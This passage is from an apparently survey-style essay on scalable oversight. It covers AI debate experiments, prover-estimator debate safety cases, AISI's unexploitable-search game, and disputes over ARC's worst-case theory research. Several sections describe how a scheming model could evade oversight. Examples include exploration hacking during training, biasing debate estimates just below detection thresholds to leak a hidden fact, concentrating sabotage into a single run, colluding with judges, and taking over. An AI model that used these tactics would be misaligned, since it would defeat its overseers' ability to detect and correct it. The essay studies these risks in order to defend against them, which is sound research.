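Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, not due to scale. Their evidence is thin, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The experiment also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

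Li and colleagues report no training experiment for their sampling protocol, but they mention that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already used a similar setup, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

### When a critique helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges' verdicts without training any debaters. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems and defended its answers, then acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with each one. A weaker model judged whether the answers were correct. The study compared this setup with consultancy, in which the judge reads only the defence. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers.

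| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

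The changes in the second and third rows could be due to chance. The first two rows have nearly the same gap in solving ability but very different results, so that gap doesn't explain when debate helps. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two failures, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken.

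Both conditions correspond to assumptions in the theory, that a debater can find the flaw and that the judge then examines it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Where debate did help, a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds had no measurable effect. The critics were free to give their honest opinion, so the study doesn't show how judges would fare against a critic trained to win.

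### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several language models as judges. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as mirror life, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or after questioning a single adviser who argued for one of the statements.

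| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people who read debates started below chance, so part of their gain may be a return to the average. After reading them, they still gave the wrong verdict more than four times in ten. The theorems need a much better judge than that, although the judge in the theorems has to answer only the small questions that remain at the end of a debate. More confident people were right more often. Among those who had read a debate and were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, but this group was only about a quarter of the sample.

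The earlier suggestion of taking a majority vote among judges works if their errors are independent. Voting helped groups of people but did not significantly help panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. The researchers had sometimes given most of the copies in a panel the same false belief. Increasing these panels from three judges to seven also made no significant difference.

Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their sides, so one always had to defend a falsehood, whereas the original proposal lets both give the same true answer. They also did not train the debaters to win.

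### The experiments of 2024

Earlier studies often made the judge weaker by hiding information. In the usual design, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. They may support their answers with quotations that the judge knows are genuine. In the comparison condition, a single consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

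In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors tested debate on questions about texts that the judge could not see. According to Carro and colleagues, debate substantially helped both people and weaker language models judge the answers, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts further. The debaters could quote from the hidden texts, and these quotations, like the pixels in the 2018 experiment, gave the judge evidence that nobody could fake.

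Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported weaker results the same year. Their study included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser on these problems, did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Some of debate's success with stories therefore probably came from showing judges passages they had not read.

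Early training experiments also used stories that the judge could not read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had failed. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate. Prover-verifier games, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and co-authors tested in 2024, train a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues note that this training aims at readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

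Another assumption is that debaters really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared debaters and judges across many levels of ability, also makes this assumption but warns that advanced models might collaborate to deceive the judge.

### Winning arguments that serve another purpose

Even if every verdict is right, a debater may have many winning arguments and choose among them for its own reasons. Holland and colleagues consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The cause is not part of the question, and the debater can suggest it without saying anything false.

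They describe such a debater with two objectives. The task objective Φ is to win the debate. The latent objective Ψ is any other effect that the debater wants the exchange to have. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective, and considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above some acceptable level. In the case they analyse, Ψ is the amount of information the debate gives the judge about a hidden yes-or-no fact, beyond what the question itself reveals.

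In one analysis of doubly-efficient debate, Alice adds a small amount Δ to each of her honest probability estimates if the hidden fact is true, and subtracts Δ if it is false. Her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's precision parameter. Over T steps, the information she discloses grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge could work out most of the hidden fact. The proof assumes that no step's outcome is nearly certain.

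With d = 150, as in the earlier example, Δ can be almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. One step then reveals almost nothing, like one toss of a very slightly bent coin. Δ²T does reach 1, but only after about 5.8 million steps, which is a long debate for one yes-or-no fact. A debater using ordinary language might disclose much more, because it can choose its evidence as well as its numbers.

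The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel honest random errors but not a constant bias. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias is 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. This threshold is lower than the previously safe bias of 1/(16d) only when W exceeds 256.

Smaller biases would still get through. Larger biases that rise and fall in a prearranged pattern would too, because they cancel out in the average. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the constant bias they studied, and they have not tested trained models.

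### Removing the freedom to choose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had raised a similar concern in 2025 in *Unexploitable search*, which considers an AI system that gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. No single answer does much harm, so a guarantee of good average performance can hold while the system pursues a hidden aim across many answers.

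If the system chose at random among equally good answers, its choices could not serve a hidden aim. Developers could try to reward randomness directly. But a model writing software could then vary the names of its variables while leaving the same security hole every time. AISI proposes a game instead:

1. Bob secretly labels some possible answers "evil". His labels need not correspond to real harm.
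2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the labels.
3. If Bob's labels don't mark her answer as evil, Alice wins.
4. Otherwise, Bob wins if he can produce an answer of similar quality that is not evil by his labels.

Suppose there are ten equally good answers. Bob does best by labelling a random nine of them evil. If Alice favoured any answer, Bob could always label it evil, so her best strategy is to choose uniformly, which wins one time in ten. AISI also assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart of similar quality. At least five of the ten answers are then harmless, so Alice gives a harmless answer at least half the time.

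That is a weak guarantee, and with unlimited computing power the game achieves only what a direct reward for randomness would. AISI hopes to strengthen it by making Bob define his labels with short prompts, such as "the advice must draw on this paper". Short prompts can describe differences that matter for safety but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would have to randomise over far fewer kinds of variation.

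One critic objected that if Bob's prompts can describe harmful answers, they can describe harmless ones too, so Bob could label the harmless answers evil and push a well-behaved Alice towards harm. A respondent argued that most prompts would have nothing to do with safety, and that an answer serving many harmful aims at once would look bad. But the respondent conceded that keeping the total rate of harmful answers low enough for high stakes would need a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code.

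The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from how a capable person would continue the same work. AISI replied that this requires fresh samples of human work and would hold the model back once it surpassed human ability. AISI suggests testing its own game by first training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then training it on the game and checking whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

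## Breaking a safety claim into named subproblems

To conclude from a theorem about debate that a particular AI system is safe to use, a developer also has to show that training produced good debaters, that the judges were accurate, and that the remaining mistakes can't do much harm. A safety case sets this out as a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its writers split the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly. They also list defeaters, which are statements that would undermine a piece of evidence if true.

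In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) break a safety claim about a hypothetical system into named subproblems. The system is a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers reset the data centre before the next run. The sketch focuses on the risk of sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

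The developers train the model with prover-estimator debate. The argument that it is then safe has four parts:

1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the model is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the model as much as a lie.

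### Good play

The first claim requires training to end near a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any change of strategy. For that to happen, such debaters must exist with realistic computing power, training must have stopped improving them, and it must not have stopped at a worse point. A proof could establish the first condition, and developers can check the second by watching rewards level off. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for the third. Efficient algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. When Guan and Hou later trained small models on the prover-estimator game, the models settled into degenerate strategies.

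A model might also engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. A debater, for example, might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another is to use the best of many attempts by a trusted model as the minimum that training should achieve.

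Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger here "mostly a hunch". But they consider the problem well defined because it concerns only how much reward the model could have earned, so developers would not have to define scheming.

### From good play to true answers

Developers can't check most of the model's research answers against the truth, so the sketch compares them with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge examine every branch. M is far too large to run in practice. The second claim then becomes two claims, that debate gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed M and that those answers are mostly true.

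The first of these is a mathematical statement, which the theorem about prover-estimator debate was meant to supply. The second depends on three conditions that need other kinds of support:

- **Sound argument trees.** A debater might define a word differently in different branches, as in the count of primes that included 5 twice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some truths may also be impossible to argue for step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running.
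- **Good human input.** Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. The sketch uses a model that imitates human judges, so developers have to trust both the people and the imitation, which might collude with the debaters. They can test people on mathematics problems with known answers, but people may judge less accurately on questions without them.
- **Stable arguments.** Small errors in the parts must not overturn the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence blank. They expect the protocol to return no answer to an unstable question, so instability would make the system less useful rather than less safe.

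They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts. People who read whole debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were often wrong. In the sketch, judges assess only the small claims at the end of a debate, but nobody has shown that their errors on those claims are small enough.

### Staying accurate in use

A model may behave differently once training ends, so under the sketch the developers continue training indefinitely, sending each answer or action to debate and retraining the model at regular intervals. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed half of all false papers, ten debates would let through about one in 1,000, but a flaw that the judges can't see would pass all ten.

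The evidence for this third claim is mostly practical. Developers have to show that they retrain often enough and that every copy of the model receives the update. Because retraining happens after mistakes are made, any mistakes before the update have to be tolerable.

### An error budget

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each remaining error is a deliberate step towards sabotage. Let n be the number of actions in a run, ε the error rate, and Z the smallest number of bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome. The sketch gives no values, so suppose for illustration that n is 1,000 and ε is 0.1%. An average run then contains one bad action.

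| Bad actions needed (Z) | How the errors fall | Chance of an unacceptable outcome in a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Independently | About 1 in 9 million |
| 10 | Ten together in every tenth run | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | Independently | 63% |
| 1 | One in every run | Certain |

The first row shows why a small error rate can be enough when the stakes are low. The second shows that a low average error rate isn't enough if the model is scheming. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take all ten bad actions in the tenth, and its error rate would still be 0.1%. The budget therefore needs a limit that holds within each run. If no run could contain more than one bad action, sabotage that requires ten in the same run would be impossible.

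The theorem about prover-estimator debate limits only the average over questions. The 5% limit in the earlier example would allow 50 bad actions per run.

When a single error would be catastrophic, keeping the risk below one in a million per run requires an ε of one in a billion, regardless of how the errors are distributed. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the model takes any of them. They also hope that people are less likely to misjudge the most severe errors, but they are "far from confident" that such ideas will work.

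Z is also hard to estimate, and it may fall as continued training makes the model more capable. Sabotage might also build up over many papers, each slightly misleading but containing nothing false. Resetting the data centre should prevent the runs from coordinating, but copies of one model might act alike without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

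### Which links are proofs

In the debate sketch, theorems are planned for only two links: that efficient debaters can play near equilibrium, and that their answers match those of a slightly perturbed M. The claims about training, exploration, judges, retraining and Z are empirical bets. Anyone who breaks the password scheme also learns how to invert the one-way function H, but when a model fools its judges, nobody learns anything comparable and the failure may go unnoticed.

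Doubts about the links also add up. If developers are 99% sure of each of the four claims, they are guaranteed only 96% confidence that all four are true. To guarantee 99.9% overall, they would need to be 99.975% sure of each.

Some safety cases instead use layers of protection, any one of which should be enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case for an AI system whose code could affect a robot, with a target of less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm. Its three layers are the AI's claimed inability to scheme, oversight that should catch dangerous code, and physical controls that should stop the robot from causing harm. If these layers failed independently, each could fail about one time in 34 and the system would still roughly meet the target. But they may not be independent, since an AI able to scheme might also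 write code that reviewers miss. According to the paper, the 1 in 40,000 figure needs more justification, and future versions will probably drop the first layer.

Naming each premise lets outsiders find a weak one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's case gave "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They also pointed to well-known cases of insiders causing severe harm. The robot case, published four months later, contains nearly the same premise.

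### Handing out the subproblems

The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. Through the Alignment Project, a research fund, the institute can offer such problems to outside researchers, many of whom have never worked on AI safety. A complexity theorist doesn't need access to a large model to look for a polynomial-time way to construct the debaters in prover-estimator debate, or for a more efficient protocol. People who study human judgment can measure which mistakes judges share. Experimenters can train models to hold back during exploration, then test ways to detect it.

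Solving some subproblems would be useful even if debate failed. For instance, an exploration guarantee could help with any training method that has a trustworthy reward. But the solutions also have to work together. Buhl and colleagues want a single protocol that prevents both obfuscated arguments and shifting definitions, not a separate protocol for each.

### Splitting helpfulness from harmlessness

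For a different kind of safety claim, a theorem can justify splitting it into subproblems. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines security for AI agents, such as a system that reads a user's email. The definition assumes a predicate φ that outputs 1 if a reply is acceptable for a given prompt and context, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write φ as a program, so it is used only to define success.

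A system is p-complete if its replies satisfy φ with probability at least p when nobody interferes. In the security game, the adversary may have powers such as seeing the model, corrupting its training data or inserting text into its context. The adversary wins if the reply violates φ. The game excludes trivial wins, such as teaching a model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The adversary's advantage is how far it raises the failure rate above 1 − p.

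The split works when φ requires two things at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One module proposes a reply, and a second accepts or rejects it. If the modules are p₁-complete and p₂-complete for their own tasks, the combined system is p-complete with

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If a system succeeds whenever both of its modules succeed, and each module succeeds 99% of the time, the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. If an adversary can add at most one percentage point to each module's failure rate, the system fails at most 4% of the time. The proof is a reduction in the cryptographic sense, since it turns an attack on the system into attacks on the modules.

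The proof sketch has a gap, though. If the first module always proposes helpful but harmful replies and the second correctly rejects them all, neither module has failed, but the user receives nothing. The bound holds only if that empty reply is acceptable under φ.

The theorem also doesn't show that either module is secure. Developers would have to estimate each module's security from tests, without a program that computes φ. Villa and colleagues add that the filter may have to be about as complex as the model it checks, which is consistent with the earlier impossibility result about filters.

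Formal definitions can also reveal that two requirements conflict. Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,000 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and wants to hide every label. It requires that an adversary trying to tell which of two possible examples was in the training set do at most 0.01 percentage points better than guessing. Villa and colleagues prove that if the training method treats the words "cat" and "dog" alike, the classifier can be right at most 60% of the time. They recommend removing confidential data before training, or making confidentiality part of φ, rather than trying to protect every example.

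### Objections from safety engineers

Safety cases come from older industries, and the British nuclear industry has used them since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished system at release. In other industries, engineers start the case when development begins, use it to change the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of many decisions made along the way, and tests are only one part of the case for its safety.

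Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Any plan to hand out subproblems faces this problem, since separate groups could each defend their own claim while nobody examines how the claims interact. Feakins and colleagues recommend identifying hazards first, reducing the risk from each at every stage, and naming someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

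The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, whose central evidence is a training method that stays in use after deployment. But the sketch starts from a pretrained model and includes little about how the company should manage safety.

Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI risks at the independent evaluator METR, has a more basic doubt about verifying safety cases. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators choose their own hypotheses, gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This suggests that a list of subproblems drawn up now may leave out important ones, though it doesn't rule out breaking a claim into parts.

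### What a current safety argument rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the safety of models the company already uses. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and an alignment assessment. The report also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

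METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

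A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The debate sketch is meant for systems that could do serious harm if they tried, so it can't rely on that argument. Most of the evidence it needs instead does not exist yet.

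## The dispute over worst-case, theory-first research

A safety argument that relies on models being too weak to do much harm will stop working as the models improve, and researchers disagree about how to find a better one. Christiano and Irving want to work out theoretically how a method could fail before anyone has to rely on it. Their critics doubt that the theoretical problem resembles the real one, or that anyone can solve it.

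### Adversaria and Basinland

Part of the disagreement is about which of Irving's two worlds we live in. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* models them on complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 essay, which described five possible worlds where different assumptions of complexity theory hold. In Adversaria, capable systems exploit every gap, so one weak link can be fatal, and a partial solution is dangerous because it makes people feel safe. In Basinland, training tends to settle into nearby good behaviour, so several partial solutions can add up to one that works. Basinland is "not safe, only non-adversarial", so developers would still need to monitor their models.

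A worst-case guarantee is nearly necessary in Adversaria, but much of the effort spent on one would be wasted in Basinland. How developers train and deploy AI may determine which world they end up in. The write-up therefore favours work that would be useful in both, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), which could help expose an attack or map the good basins.

### Finding failures on paper

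Christiano's first argument for worst-case research is that it is faster. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than predicting how it will behave in practice, so a researcher can discard bad ideas without training a model.

*My research methodology* gives the example of a proposed method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data. Christiano imagined an AI system that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions from the simulation. An overseer needs facts about people and objects, but including them would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. He then noticed that this scenario contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. But the method still fails if the AI system, without simulating every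 atom, thinks in terms that are simpler than ours and alien to us, so he resumed looking for a better one.

Many people object that no real network works like the ones in these stories. Christiano replies that a capable network's reasoning will probably include steps that resemble logical deduction or a physical simulation, and that he knows of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A messy model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. His argument is a good reason to reject methods that fail on simple models, but it doesn't show that methods that work on simple models will also work on messy ones, which Christiano would take on next.

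He does not think theory is enough on its own, either. Even if it produces a good algorithm, he expects the practical work to outweigh the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. Only experiments can show, for instance, whether the safe version of a system costs 1% more to train or a hundred times more. In 2021 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was available. By 2026 he had come to favor empirical work more strongly. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

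Christiano also appeals to the history of cryptography. Early cryptographers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message give an efficient attacker no useful information about its contents. He admits that a theorist can write down a difficult network of points and lines exactly, while nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Cryptographers could also choose to build schemes from parts they could prove things about, whereas alignment researchers have to deal with whatever training produces.

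### Confidence before superintelligence

Irving's main complaint about the AI companies' approach is that all their evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls arguing about this around 2018 with Dario Amodei, a co-author of the debate proposal who now heads Anthropic. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to stay good as developers scaled it up, while Irving expected something to change once the model became more capable than its supervisors.

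Irving gives an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions and to avoid racist statements. When they also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote very racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that a more capable model would surely apply the rule to poems too. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but thinks developers are relying on it too heavily. The example supports only part of his case, because the Sparrow team could see the problem by reading the poems.

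Failures that leave no chance for correction are a more serious problem. AlphaGo's developers sometimes produced a version that looked superhuman when playing copies of itself and then lost badly to a person. They changed the training and tried again. Work on capabilities can always proceed like this, because a weak model is useless and somebody eventually notices. Irving asks what would happen if alignment work failed as often as capabilities work, say 20% of the time. A company could tolerate losing one generation of models in five to poor performance. But if one generation in five took over the world, and the failures were independent, humanity would have only about a 33% chance of getting through five generations.

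Christiano explains why passing more tests may not help. Developers who penalise bad behaviour may get a model more strongly directed at avoiding penalties, and a model whose goal is to be deployed will behave well in every evaluation. We would expect good test results from either of these models as well as from an aligned one.

Experiments are still useful. Barnes's experiments with people revealed obfuscated arguments, the best-known obstacle to debate, and Irving says that theorists can easily model the problem now that they know about it. He recommends combining theory with small experiments designed to reproduce an obstacle that researchers expect later. His argument is therefore a stronger case against testing only the latest models than for proving theorems first.

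### Whether there is an adversary, and whether anyone can beat it

The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner object that trained networks may not behave like adversaries, in which case demanding worst-case guarantees wastes effort. An attacker looks for weaknesses because it already has a goal, while gradient descent only adjusts weights to fit the training signal.

Some experiments suggest that training produces orderly results. Irving describes work in which models trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators, and other work in which training on good behaviour improved models in unrelated ways. A model's traits seem to come in correlated bundles, much as a person's views on one political issue predict their views on others. If developers could keep a good bundle intact throughout training, they might be in something like Basinland. Irving calls this potentially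 good news that nobody understands well. But heavy training can disturb the bundles. For example, researchers who trained models to be more consistent accidentally made their written reasoning harder to follow.

Christiano's method doesn't depend on the worst case being likely. He says he doesn't know if or when his failure stories would come true, only that he can't rule them out. This invites another objection, that there may be no method that is safe in every case nobody can rule out.

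In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano compared egregious misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger. Careless code allows this, but good code should prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet real bridges rarely do. A critic answered that nobody can yet sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that stays up.

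Christiano concedes that he wouldn't expect a bridge to survive the worst case, and that his optimism about alignment comes from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He also makes a more general argument from theoretical computer science, where people who work on a problem for long enough surprisingly often either solve it or find out why they can't. Even for P versus NP, which remains unsolved, researchers have proved that certain kinds of proof cannot settle it. An impossibility result for alignment would be useful in the same way. Still, he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach.

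A worst-case goal may also be stricter than anyone needs. In 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, and the danger is that companies apply them badly. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's. A commenter thought he was far too generous to existing methods, describing them as mostly ordinary reinforcement learning with no good prospect of scaling.

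He works on ARC's plan anyway because the existing methods could all fail together. Some rely on training to generalise well, and others on people recognising malicious behaviour when somebody points it out. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. After accounting for other factors, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for one small organisation.

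### Finding the right problem

A proof about the wrong problem is useless, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has stressed that finding the right formal problem may be the hard part. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made a similar point. Judging whether an employee did what a manager intended requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and how the action affected other people. Much of that information is not in the employee's head, and by the same reasoning much of it is not in a model's weights. The commenter objected that formal work starts from a reward function or catastrophe detector that is assumed to have already settled these matters.

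The objection is strongest against attempts to define good behaviour in general. In 2021, Christiano had the narrower aim of preventing AI systems from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. This doesn't require a general definition of good behaviour, just as one can recognise an embezzler without a full account of what the manager wanted. Still, he admits that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise" and says only that he feels there is some precise problem behind it.

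Irving is more hopeful about definitions, largely because so few people have looked for them. Research on the bundles of traits described above is only a year or two old. Strong theorists might find the right definitions in six months or a year if these need little mathematics, but the definitions will come too late if they need decades of theory-building.

Deep learning may also be too messy for any theory simple enough to use. Irving answers that an engineer can calculate how a steel beam bends without a theory of atoms, and a theory of fast systems that rely on many learned rules of thumb might work without the details of any particular network. But a simplification can leave out what matters. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* notes that a complexity theorist's model of machine learning might show which problems are tractable without explaining why training works in practice.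 The evidence so far is mixed. ARC's best theorem covers networks with random weights, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained on prover-estimator debate never reached the good equilibrium that the protocol's theorem describes.

### Doubts from people who worked at ARC

In *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi explains why he left ARC after 15 months. He was very sceptical from the start, but stayed hoping that his colleagues would convince him or that he could show them the plan didn't work. Neither happened. He spent most of his time asking variations of three questions: what it means to estimate a probability as well as the model knows it, how an explanation could carry over to a robot that the AI system builds, and what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour. The answers sounded convincing at the time, but he could never reproduce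 them. He says he can't tell whether the arguments were sound and he failed to understand them, or whether they were the "elaborate self-delusions" of people who argue better than he does.

Someone who had discussed the details with Matolcsi replied that his objections lie several layers deep, and that deciding whether they are fatal requires examining those details. Matolcsi disagreed, because friends with no background in the subject usually reached the same questions within minutes. His account shows a drawback of leaving the central terms undefined, since a mathematician who worked on the plan full-time could neither accept nor refute it, but it does not show that the plan is wrong.

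Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and also left unconvinced. In a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Vaintrob accepted that reasoning about independence is useful but saw little reason to make it the foundation for explaining all neural networks. Vaintrob compared this idea to Stephen Wolfram's belief that cellular automata can explain all of physics. Cellular automata may be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the basis of everything. ARC replied that this was "probably the best critique" of its agenda since it began work on heuristic explanations.

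Vaintrob later withdrew part of the criticism. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* says that ARC's aim of combining logic and statistics in one language had seemed to confuse two separate subjects. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle changed Vaintrob's mind. A circuit might always output 0 because of a theorem, if it checks cases of something that is always true, or for a statistical reason, if its gates are heavily biased towards 0. A complete account of surprising circuits would need both kinds of reason. Vaintrob now thinks the question is real, but expects the theory to be of little use against cryptographically hidden deception. Vaintrob also does not think ARC's results are exciting enough yet to show that the approach is productive.

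In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher described a fallback, saying that the best case for the work does not depend on anomaly detection or on estimating the probability of catastrophe. The researcher said that a theory of heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. Matolcsi agreed that such a theory would be exciting but argued that it would still have to separate facts about the training data from facts about the network. The researcher came to agree, so the fallback avoids only some of the plan's difficulties.

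### Cheaper proofs

For most of this dispute, theory was slow because few people could do it. By 2026 AI systems could prove or refute major conjectures. One early case was the refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In December an internal OpenAI model refuted ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling.

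Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because proofs can be checked. AI systems learn fastest from tasks with a clear right answer, and a proof checker rejects a bad argument however plausible it sounds. Experiments now take less work because coding agents can run them, but someone still has to interpret the results.

AI systems can reduce the work of finding a proof only once somebody has stated the problem. They can search for a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture because every term in it has a definition, but they can't do this for mechanistic anomaly detection, which nobody has turned into a conjecture. Easier proofs therefore make the objection about finding the right problem more important. They may also help to answer it, because a researcher can try a definition, see what follows from it and discard it much sooner.

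### Resolution's bet

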